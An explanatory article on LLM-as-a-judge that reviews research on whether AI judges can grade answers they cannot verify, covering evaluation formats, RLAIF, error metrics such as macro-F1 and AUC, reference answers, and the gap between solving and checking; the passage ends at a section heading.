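# Can AI judges check answers they cannot fully verify, and does a stronger judge help?

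## What is an AI judge, and when can it not check an answer?

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades, compares or labels a language model's answers. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". People used to read thousands of answers themselves to decide which were right, or which of two was better, and AI judges have taken over that work. Developers use the grades to measure how good a model is and as the reward when training new models. Often, though, the judge has to grade work that it cannot fully verify. A more capable judge helps much more with some causes of this problem than with others.

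### What goes in and what comes out

The judge reads a prompt containing a question, the judged model's answer and instructions on what counts as good. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described three formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference answer known to be correct. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that, besides giving a score, ranking or label, a judge can explain its grade and suggest improvements to the answer.

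The format determines how hard the judge's job is. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave thirteen AI judges trivia questions with reference answers and told them to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". These judges only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing. Without the reference answers, they would have had to know the trivia themselves.

### From measuring models to training them

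Measurement is the simpler use. Researchers put the same questions to several models, let the judge grade the answers and compare the totals.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training models, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer people would choose. The preference model's scores then serve as the reward, so the model in training becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge compares the answers instead of people.

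RLAIF began with *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They had a model write two responses to each of a large set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. They then gave a judge, which they called the feedback model, the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the judge assigned to A and B as the label, rather than only its choice, so the label recorded how close the decision was. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. For helpfulness they kept 135,296 human labels, and they trained one preference model on the mixture.

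Harmlessness was a fairly easy place to start. A judge can mostly tell from the reply itself, with little outside knowledge, whether it helps someone break into a neighbour's wifi, one of the paper's examples. Later work took on harder tasks and derived the reward more directly from the judge. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried dropping the preference model and having the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, so a judge that put 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 6 would produce a score of 7.4, which they then rescaled. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked a judge eight times whether a mathematics solution had reached the right answer and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six out of eight gave 0.75.

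Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers to their mathematics problems but withheld them from training to imitate tasks that have no answer key. They point out that when a key exists, developers can use it directly and need no judge. AI judges are therefore most in demand for tasks where their verdicts are hardest to check. Kenton and colleagues include summaries of long documents and open-ended research among their examples of tasks without a key. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar frontier, where judges use a rubric, or list of criteria, to grade answers in subjects without verifiable answers.

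### Why AI judges replaced people

Cost and speed explain most of the shift. Lee and colleagues estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and in their experiments the cheaper labels worked about as well. People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to those from an untreated baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels (RLHF), a difference within the noise. As for speed, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduate-level researchers took 10.4 minutes on average to compare two answers of similar quality. Models also do not tire or misread the guidelines as human annotators do, according to Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

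A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made the practice respectable. They wrote 80 two-part questions, named the set MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Then they compared the preferences of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement. With ties included, the numbers fall to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. Some of the 85% comes from easy cases, since agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal.

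A more basic problem is that each vote combined accuracy with relevance, creativity and whatever else the voter cared about. A judge can match human preferences and still be wrong about the facts, because human annotators skip details too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of paid online workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it far less. In a further experiment, the researchers carefully checked a sample of answers themselves and found more factual errors than the workers had reported. The workers missed more of these errors when an answer sounded assertive.

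Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether people could spot planted factual errors. They took 100 pairs of factual answers, mostly five sentences long, and put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Human annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie. Of the remaining pairs, they picked the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

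These results weaken the usual way of validating a judge, which is to compare its grades with human ones. If an AI judge and a human annotator both miss the same wrong date, they count as agreeing. Chehbouni and colleagues make the general point that correlation with human judgement is only as useful as the human judgement is reliable. Calderon and colleagues found that many studies use a model's labels without even measuring how well they match human ones.

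### Four reasons a judge cannot check

The phrase "the judge cannot verify the answer" covers at least four different situations.

The judge may lack the fact it needs to check an answer. Suppose someone asks when their town's public swimming pool opened, and a model answers 1974. If the judge does not have the date, it can assess the answer's tone and grammar but has nothing to compare 1974 with.

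An AI judge may be unable to follow an answer's reasoning. Suppose an answer uses a page of compound interest calculations to work out whether a family should pay off its mortgage early. The question supplies every figure, but the judge loses track of the calculation before the line where a yearly rate becomes a monthly one. Findeis and colleagues describe the likely result in the case of computer code, where an annotator who does not understand the syntax may judge by style instead.

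Sometimes a judge cannot check an answer because it lacks the necessary evidence. Suppose a model summarises a tenant's phone call with a landlord, and the judge sees the summary but not the transcript. The summary says the rent goes up in March, but May would sound just as plausible, and the judge cannot use general knowledge to work out which month the landlord said.

An answer may also contain more details than the judge checks. For example, a two-week travel plan might list sixty train times, with the full timetable included in the judge's prompt. The judge could check any of these times, but it checks only some, finds them correct and approves the plan. It misses an error on day nine, a Sunday, when the listed train does not run.

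Real cases mix these causes. A judge grading a medical summary may lack part of the patient's file and skim the rest. The distinction still matters because each cause needs a different fix. A more capable model knows more facts and follows longer arguments, so it helps with the swimming pool and the mortgage. Whether it helps with the phone call and the travel plan has to be tested. A stronger judge might notice that a summary contradicts itself, or work through all sixty trains, but greater capability guarantees neither. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without the source text behind an answer and found that a more capable judge did not make up for the missing source.

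A stronger judge may also not exist. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next, so the judge would be weaker than the model it judges. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate without help.

### How to count a judge's mistakes

A judge can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge marks as correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that it marks as wrong. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, of which 80 are in fact correct (the numbers are invented):

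| | Judge marks "correct" | Judge marks "wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 (false acceptances) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The judge grades 84 of 100 answers correctly, but a judge that marked every answer "correct" would be right on 80. It accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, or 60%, and credits the judged model with 88 correct answers when the true number is 80. Thakur and colleagues found the same problem with real judges, some of which agreed with human graders on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one.

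Macro-F1 is a grading score from 0 to 1 that counts performance on correct and on wrong answers equally. The score for each verdict is twice the number of times the judge gave it rightly, divided by the sum of the number of times the judge gave it and the number of answers that deserved it. For "correct" this is 152 / (88 + 80), or 0.90. For "wrong" it is 16 / (12 + 20), or 0.50. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.70. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44, although its accuracy is 0.80. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 because accuracy would favour a judge that leans towards one verdict by default. Kenton and colleagues use a related measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also uses all four cells of the table. It is 0 for guessing, 1 for a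 perfect judge, and 0.43 for the judge whose macro-F1 is 0.70.

Many judges give scores rather than verdicts, and the results then depend heavily on where the pass mark is set. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) does not require a pass mark. It is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the judge gives only verdicts, it orders 608 pairs correctly and 48 incorrectly, and ties the other 944. With each tie counted as half a correctly ordered pair, the AUC is 0.675.

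A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a judge that gives every correct answer a 9 and every wrong answer an 8 has a perfect AUC, but with a pass mark of 7 it accepts every wrong answer. Some evaluations, including *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), therefore report both measures.

Macro-F1 gives both verdicts equal weight, but the two kinds of mistake harm training differently. A false rejection withholds reward from a good answer, while a false acceptance, according to Elasky and colleagues, teaches the model being trained that flawed reasoning is acceptable. If the judge in the table were supplying the reward, 12 of the 88 answers it rewarded would be wrong.

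## Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

A judge can usually grade a question it cannot answer if the prompt includes the correct answer. Without it, judges often do little better than guessing on these questions, and several studies find that they approve too many answers. But the ability to answer a question is only loosely related to the ability to grade it, since judges also misgrade questions they can answer and sometimes detect errors they could not have fixed.

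### Grading finance questions with and without the answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between answering and grading. It sorted questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 business and finance questions for the study, each with a worked answer. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a customer's accounts for 2023. The customer pays $3,000 on 1 April 2023 and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. An answer of $3,000, the amount the customer paid that year, would be wrong but plausible.

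The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 answers "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The graders marked an answer incorrect if any part of it was wrong. All three chose the same verdict, correct or incorrect, for 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict and kept the other 1,036.

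Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge graded every answer five times, and the majority verdict counted. The judges had no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or one written by a person.

Krumdick and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well judges and people agreed, because it discounts agreement that would arise by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement, so 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. For example, the invented judge in the previous section's table was right on 84 of 100 answers. It marked 88% of them "correct", and 80% were. Random verdicts in those proportions would match the truth 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 72.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or 0.41, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.84.

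These are the kappas for grading one answer at a time:

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Reference by the judge | Reference by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
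| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly to 0.16 (±0.14) on those it had got wrong, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Yi 1.5 34B, which agreed with people least on questions it could answer, had the smallest drop.

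With a human-written reference, GPT-4o reached 0.81 on the questions it had got wrong, compared with 0.59 on the others (last column). This suggests that the questions it got wrong are not simply harder for anyone to grade, since GPT-4o graded those answers well once it had the right one.

A judge's own answer was a poor substitute. In a separate task, the judges saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. The difference is within the margins of error, but there is no sign that its own wrong answers helped.

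Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small judge with human references could outperform a larger one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five, scored 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 and 0.13 with references it wrote itself. The comparison is rough because each judge got different questions right.

### The reference has to be right

Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found faults in 15. Some gave a wrong answer, and others reached the right one by invalid reasoning. Researchers had been using these references by default to grade other models, so they sometimes penalised a model for being right.

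The researchers then compared kinds of reference, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference edited to contain a mistake. A reference from an unrelated question did not lower kappa, which was 0.50. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit of human-written references by having people check machine-written answers, which takes less work than writing them.

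With the edited references, judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. Occasionally a judge noticed the mistake, overruled the reference and graded the answer correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges on references that contradicted what they had learned in training. It replaced the correct name in a reference with a wrong one, then paired the reference with answers that matched either version. The judges' scores became unreliable. Trusting its own memory over the reference helps a judge when the reference is wrong, but when its memory is wrong, it discards the information it needs to grade the answer.

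References also omit some correct answers, and a judge that relies on references alone gives those answers low scores, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Averaging several judges does not help if they all use the same incomplete references. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, when only one answer was acceptable, a reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference led the judge to object to correct sentences.

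### Solving and judging the same questions

Krumdick and colleagues worked mainly in one field, whereas *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) covers several. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built it from existing sets of hard questions with answer keys. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Then they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Since the same model had written both, a judge could learn little from their style. The test has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

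Each judge saw every pair of answers twice, once in each order. It scored a point only if it chose the correct answer at least once and never chose the wrong one. Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the level of guessing, but this assumes that a guessing judge picks the same answer when the order changes. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. A score below 50% may therefore reflect inconsistency, and does not show that a judge prefers wrong answers.

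On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it only named the better answer and 56.6% when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it replies, scored highest, at 80.9%. All these models date from early 2025 or before. In the newer *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a judge called JEV was right on 88.3% of 4,850 judgments, and the best openly available model was right on 89.0%. Those totals combine JudgeBench with two other test sets, RewardBench and HaluEval. They may overstate the judges' ability, because Tan and colleagues had already found accuracies of up to 97% on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

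The more lasting result comes from a side experiment, in which Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves:

| Model | Questions solved | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge closely tracks the ability to solve, but the match is weaker than the two columns suggest because guessing yields a higher score in judging. A judge that guesses consistently gets half the pairs right, while guessing solves fewer than half of the problems. GPT-4o solved more than half of the questions but picked the right answer only slightly more often than a consistent guesser would.

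The results also differ by subject, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. In mathematics, all four models were more accurate at judging than at solving. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the problems. A judge can easily find some mistakes in mathematics without redoing the whole problem.

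The choice of questions also affects a judge's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues tested it on 270 new pairs built from its own answers. They deliberately used questions that the model could not reliably answer correctly.

### Judges that know the answer and still get it wrong

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, checked question by question whether judges fail on the same questions they cannot solve, which averages cannot show. They had models solve problems and also choose between a better and a worse answer to each. As in JudgeBench, models that solved more problems also judged better. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, all the models reached about 95% accuracy in judging, so most of the difference between them had come from whether they knew the answer.

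Yet the models chose the wrong answer on 14% to 37% of the problems they could solve, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Sun and colleagues attribute these errors to the change of task from solving to judging. A model that finds the solution when asked for it often fails to find it when asked for a verdict, and then assesses the two answers without knowing the right one.

Their remedy was to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve each problem before judging. On problems with an answer key, half of the model's reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. Its average accuracy on four tests of judging rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. GPT-4o also improved on JudgeBench when it wrote its own answer first. In Krumdick and colleagues' results, however, writing its own reference helped GPT-4o slightly on questions it had answered correctly and not at all on the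 others.

### The judge as a private solver

In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the link between solving and judging. They studied systems that improve an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping a new version only if it scores better. The score normally comes from an answer key, and they wanted to know when a judge could replace the key.

They assume that a judge without a reference answer solves the question privately and accepts the candidate answer (the one it has to grade) if it matches the judge's own solution. Two probabilities then describe the judge. The first, c, is the chance that its private solution is right, which is also the chance that it accepts a correct candidate. The second, ρ (rho), is the chance that, when the candidate is wrong, the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer and therefore accepts it.

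The AUC follows from these two numbers. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random:

- With probability c(1 − ρ), the judge accepts the correct answer and rejects the wrong one, so it orders the pair correctly.
- With probability (1 − c)ρ, it does the reverse.
- Otherwise it accepts both or rejects both. This has probability cρ + (1 − c)(1 − ρ), and a tie counts as half.

Adding the first probability to half of the third gives

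AUC = c(1 − ρ) + ½[cρ + (1 − c)(1 − ρ)] = ½(1 + c − ρ).

The arithmetic holds for any judge that only accepts or rejects. The hypothetical judge in the previous section accepted 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and ½(1 + 0.95 − 0.60) gives 0.675, the same result as counting pairs. Chen and colleagues add the claim that a judge's acceptance rate for correct answers equals its ability to solve the question.

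Suppose a judge solves 62.6% of a set of four-option questions, as Claude Sonnet did in one test. If its errors are independent of the candidate's and fall evenly on the three wrong options, the chance that it picks the candidate's wrong option is ρ = 0.374 / 3, or about 0.125. The AUC is then ½(1 + 0.626 − 0.125), or about 0.75. If the judge instead always picks the candidate's wrong option when both are wrong, ρ rises to 0.374 and the AUC falls to 0.626. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but it endorses three times as many of the candidate's wrong answers in the second.

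A judge does better than chance only if c is greater than ρ. If errors are spread evenly over k options, c must exceed 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing. On questions with free-text answers, independent errors almost never match, so ρ is close to 0 and the AUC is close to (1 + c)/2. Shared errors can remove this advantage. If two wrong answers to the same question always match, the AUC equals c, and a judge that solves 40% of the questions does worse than chance.

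At c = 0 the formula becomes ½(1 − ρ), so a judge that can never solve the question is at chance if it never repeats the candidate's mistake, and below chance if it sometimes does. Krumdick and colleagues' table allows a rough check of this, because kappa is positive only when a judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. On the questions they had got wrong, all five judges had positive kappas, from 0.03 to 0.18, without a reference. If c was 0 there, they must have used some information other than a private solution.

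This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the researchers sampled only one answer per question. A model that failed once might have succeeded on another attempt, for instance while grading. For Phi 4, at 0.03, there may have been no signal.

### How the formula fared in tests

Chen and colleagues measured c by having each judge answer the questions without help. They treat the formula with evenly spread errors as an upper limit, since both random noise in the scores and shared errors push the AUC down. The answers under review came from Claude Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet:

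| Task | Judge | c | Upper limit for AUC | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate-level science, four options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate-level science, four options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

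Sonnet solved only slightly more of the mathematics questions than the 20% expected from guessing, and its grades on them were worthless. Its grades on factual questions were informative. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but graded the answers less well, so judges can't be ranked by solving skill alone. Haiku's AUC of 0.634 is almost equal to its c of 0.633, and the formula makes the two equal when errors are fully shared. Fully shared errors are plausible because Haiku was grading its own answers, though noisy scores could produce the same AUC.

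The last row's score of 0.794 exceeds the limit of 0.694. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that seeing a candidate answer with its reasoning helps a judge solve the question, so c is higher during grading than in the closed-book test. They suggest that a c of 0.66 would be enough, but their formula requires about 0.69. Sun and colleagues also found that models solved questions less well when they had to judge, so this explanation may not hold.

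The other explanation is that easy questions inflate the AUC. For example, an easy question might have nine correct answers and one wrong one, and a hard question one correct answer and nine wrong ones. A judge that never reads the answers could give every answer to the easy question an 8 and every answer to the hard one a 4. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, it would rank 81 correctly, rank 1 incorrectly and tie 18. Its AUC would be 0.90, although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question.

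To remove this effect, Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same question. Sonnet's AUC on factual questions then fell from 0.855 to the 0.735 in the table, while its AUC in mathematics changed little, from 0.457 to 0.489. They could not correct the science results this way because they had only one answer to each question. Both science results may therefore be too high, including the one that is consistent with the limit.

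The limit is also only as accurate as the estimate of c. Sonnet appeared to solve 84.0% of the science questions when counting only those it finished, and 62.6% when counting unfinished attempts as failures. It solved 54.7% of a newer set of similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training. With four options, a c of 0.84 would put the limit at 0.89, and a developer relying on that figure would expect a far better judge than the one Chen and colleagues observed.

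Results were similar for four judges from other companies, though without the correction for easy questions. In mathematics, they solved between 8% and 21% of the problems and had AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, had an AUC of 0.76 on science, where it solved 73% of the questions. Its AUC on mathematics was 0.31, where it solved 8% and usually reached its length limit before giving an answer. However, being able to solve some questions did not ensure good grading. MiMo-7B solved 42% of the science questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but its AUC there was 0.47.

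In a final test, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which rewritten instructions to keep. A judge that had shown a clear signal on factual questions accepted no harmful rewrites, but it rejected 44% of the useful ones. Judges without a clear signal accepted 33% of harmful rewrites on factual questions and 50% in mathematics. These rates are rough because each condition had only two or three runs. Even the judge with a clear signal produced no better final instructions than accepting rewrites at random.

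The formula applies only when a question has one right answer and the judge grades without a rubric or outside evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it underrates judges when a quick check, such as looking at the units, exposes a mistake.

### Why uncertain judges say yes

Another weakness of the private-solver account concerns the direction of the errors. If a judge privately arrives at a wrong answer to a free-text question, the candidate answer will rarely match it, so the judge should reject nearly every candidate, right or wrong. Its typical mistake would be rejecting a correct answer.

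Real judges tend to err the other way. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found that judges in three languages gave incorrect answers too much credit when they had no reference answer. Adding a reference answer reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. In a sample checked against human labels, these changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the labels.

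*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports the same leaning toward acceptance in a task without a single right answer. Fourteen models judged model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs. They often accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would have an AUC of about 0.6, but its accuracy would still be high if most of the feedback were valid.

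Judges show a similar pattern when they score answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges that rated single answers without a reference, and found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale and changed from one run to the next. The paper attributes this to most answers looking good in isolation. This fits a judge that starts from the candidate answer and approves it unless something looks wrong, rather than solving the question independently.

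A judge may also recognise good work in general without being able to check a particular answer. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that judges of mathematical solutions favoured answers from the better model even when those answers were wrong. The researchers could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as its parts of speech. The judges reliably identified which model was better on average, but using them to improve performance on the task largely failed. Such verdicts can help to rank models but give little help in deciding whether a particular solution is right.

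More recent models show a weaker form of the same link between ability and judgement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect. A small model then revised each answer twice, once with a hint about the error and once without. The researchers selected cases in which only the revision with the hint fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash which revision was better. Gemini chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without a hint, and 72.2% of the time when it needed one.

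Gemini 3 Flash often judged errors correctly even when it had failed to fix them alone, perhaps because it could see the corrected version next to the faulty one. Seeing both versions helped less when a more capable model wrote the revisions. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them. When only the revision written with the hint was correct, the judge preferred it in 54.6% of cases.

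## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A model can sometimes recognise a correct answer it could not have produced, as Gemini 3 Flash did with errors it had failed to fix. The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. The gap is large when an answer contains something the judge can test easily, and it disappears when checking an answer requires the same knowledge as producing it.

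### What makes a check cheap

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. A solver who tries dividing by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. A judge can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that settles whether the answer is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, optimisation problems in which a second set of numbers proves that no better solution exists.

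*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can build a solver from it, by proposing candidates and testing each one. What separates checking from solving is therefore the cost of the search. (Whether a solver can in general avoid that search is the P versus NP question in computer science.)

A historical claim, such as the swimming pool's opening date in the first section, has no certificate that the judge could check by multiplying numbers or running code. The judge therefore has no advantage over the private solver of the previous section.

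Many easy checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. If an answer gives the area of a field in metres, it must be wrong, but an answer in square metres may still have the wrong number. A biography must contain an error if its subject graduates before being born, though an invented life can have consistent dates. Running a program on a test case can expose a fault but can't prove that the program works on other inputs.

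*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how answers can be checked in physics and biology. A judge can sometimes reject a physics answer quickly because it breaks a conservation law or has the wrong sign. In biology, a model can check a complementary DNA strand letter by letter. A reading frame, a stretch of DNA that could encode a protein, is harder to check because a candidate can meet several simple conditions and still have a flaw that shows up only in a scan of its full length. The models almost never produced correct reading frames, yet several could tell valid ones from invalid ones. Networks of electrical resistors were harder still to check, and models that failed to reconstruct the solution made systematic errors even when they worked at length.

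### How large the gap is in practice

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems. Its measure, verifier gain, is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. The judge in the first section's table accepted 88 answers, of which 76 (86.4%) were correct. Since 80% of all answers were correct, its gain is 6.4 percentage points. That is roughly how much accuracy would rise if a developer kept drawing new answers until the judge accepted one.

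Gains were higher on Sudoku, 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) and two sets of school mathematics problems. To check a completed Sudoku, a judge only has to look for repeated digits. Gains were lower on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

Lu and colleagues also say that a checker has no shortcut for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). But Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) mention one in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a randomised test called Freivalds' check. The checker multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. For two 100-by-100 grids, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. The test doesn't help a judge that redoes the whole multiplication,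 so how much easier checking is than producing depends on the judge's method as well as on the task.

Lu and colleagues report that larger judges were more accurate and rejected fewer correct answers, but did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones and often accepted more. Strong reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. One probable reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The strong models were more useful as judges of other families' answers.

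How much easier checking is also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, each as both solver and judge, on 12 sets of problems. The stronger the solver, the more of its errors the judges missed. On harder problems, judges rejected more of the correct answers, but their detection of wrong ones showed no clear trend. With strong solvers, or with very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. A judge that works well now may therefore catch fewer errors when developers use it on a stronger model.

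Checking an answer can be easier than producing it even for facts, the least promising case. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could recall it, much as a person may recognise a name they couldn't think of. With enough training, this gap usually closed.

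GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. When it judged proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. The formula in the previous section gives an AUC of ½(1 + 0.80 − 0.12) = 0.84, whereas a private solver that knew half the scores could reach at most 0.75.

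The factual gap vanished for events with too little web coverage, which models could neither recall nor check, and for well-covered facts, such as recent S&P 500 closing prices, which they could both recall and check. The NBA result may seem to conflict with the low gains that Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. One likely explanation is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, while Lu and colleagues used wrong answers that a model had treated as correct.

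Models can also be worse at recognising facts than at producing them. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when questioned, but confirmed both the new and the old answer when asked to check them. A judge with this weakness would approve outdated answers that it would not give itself.

### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

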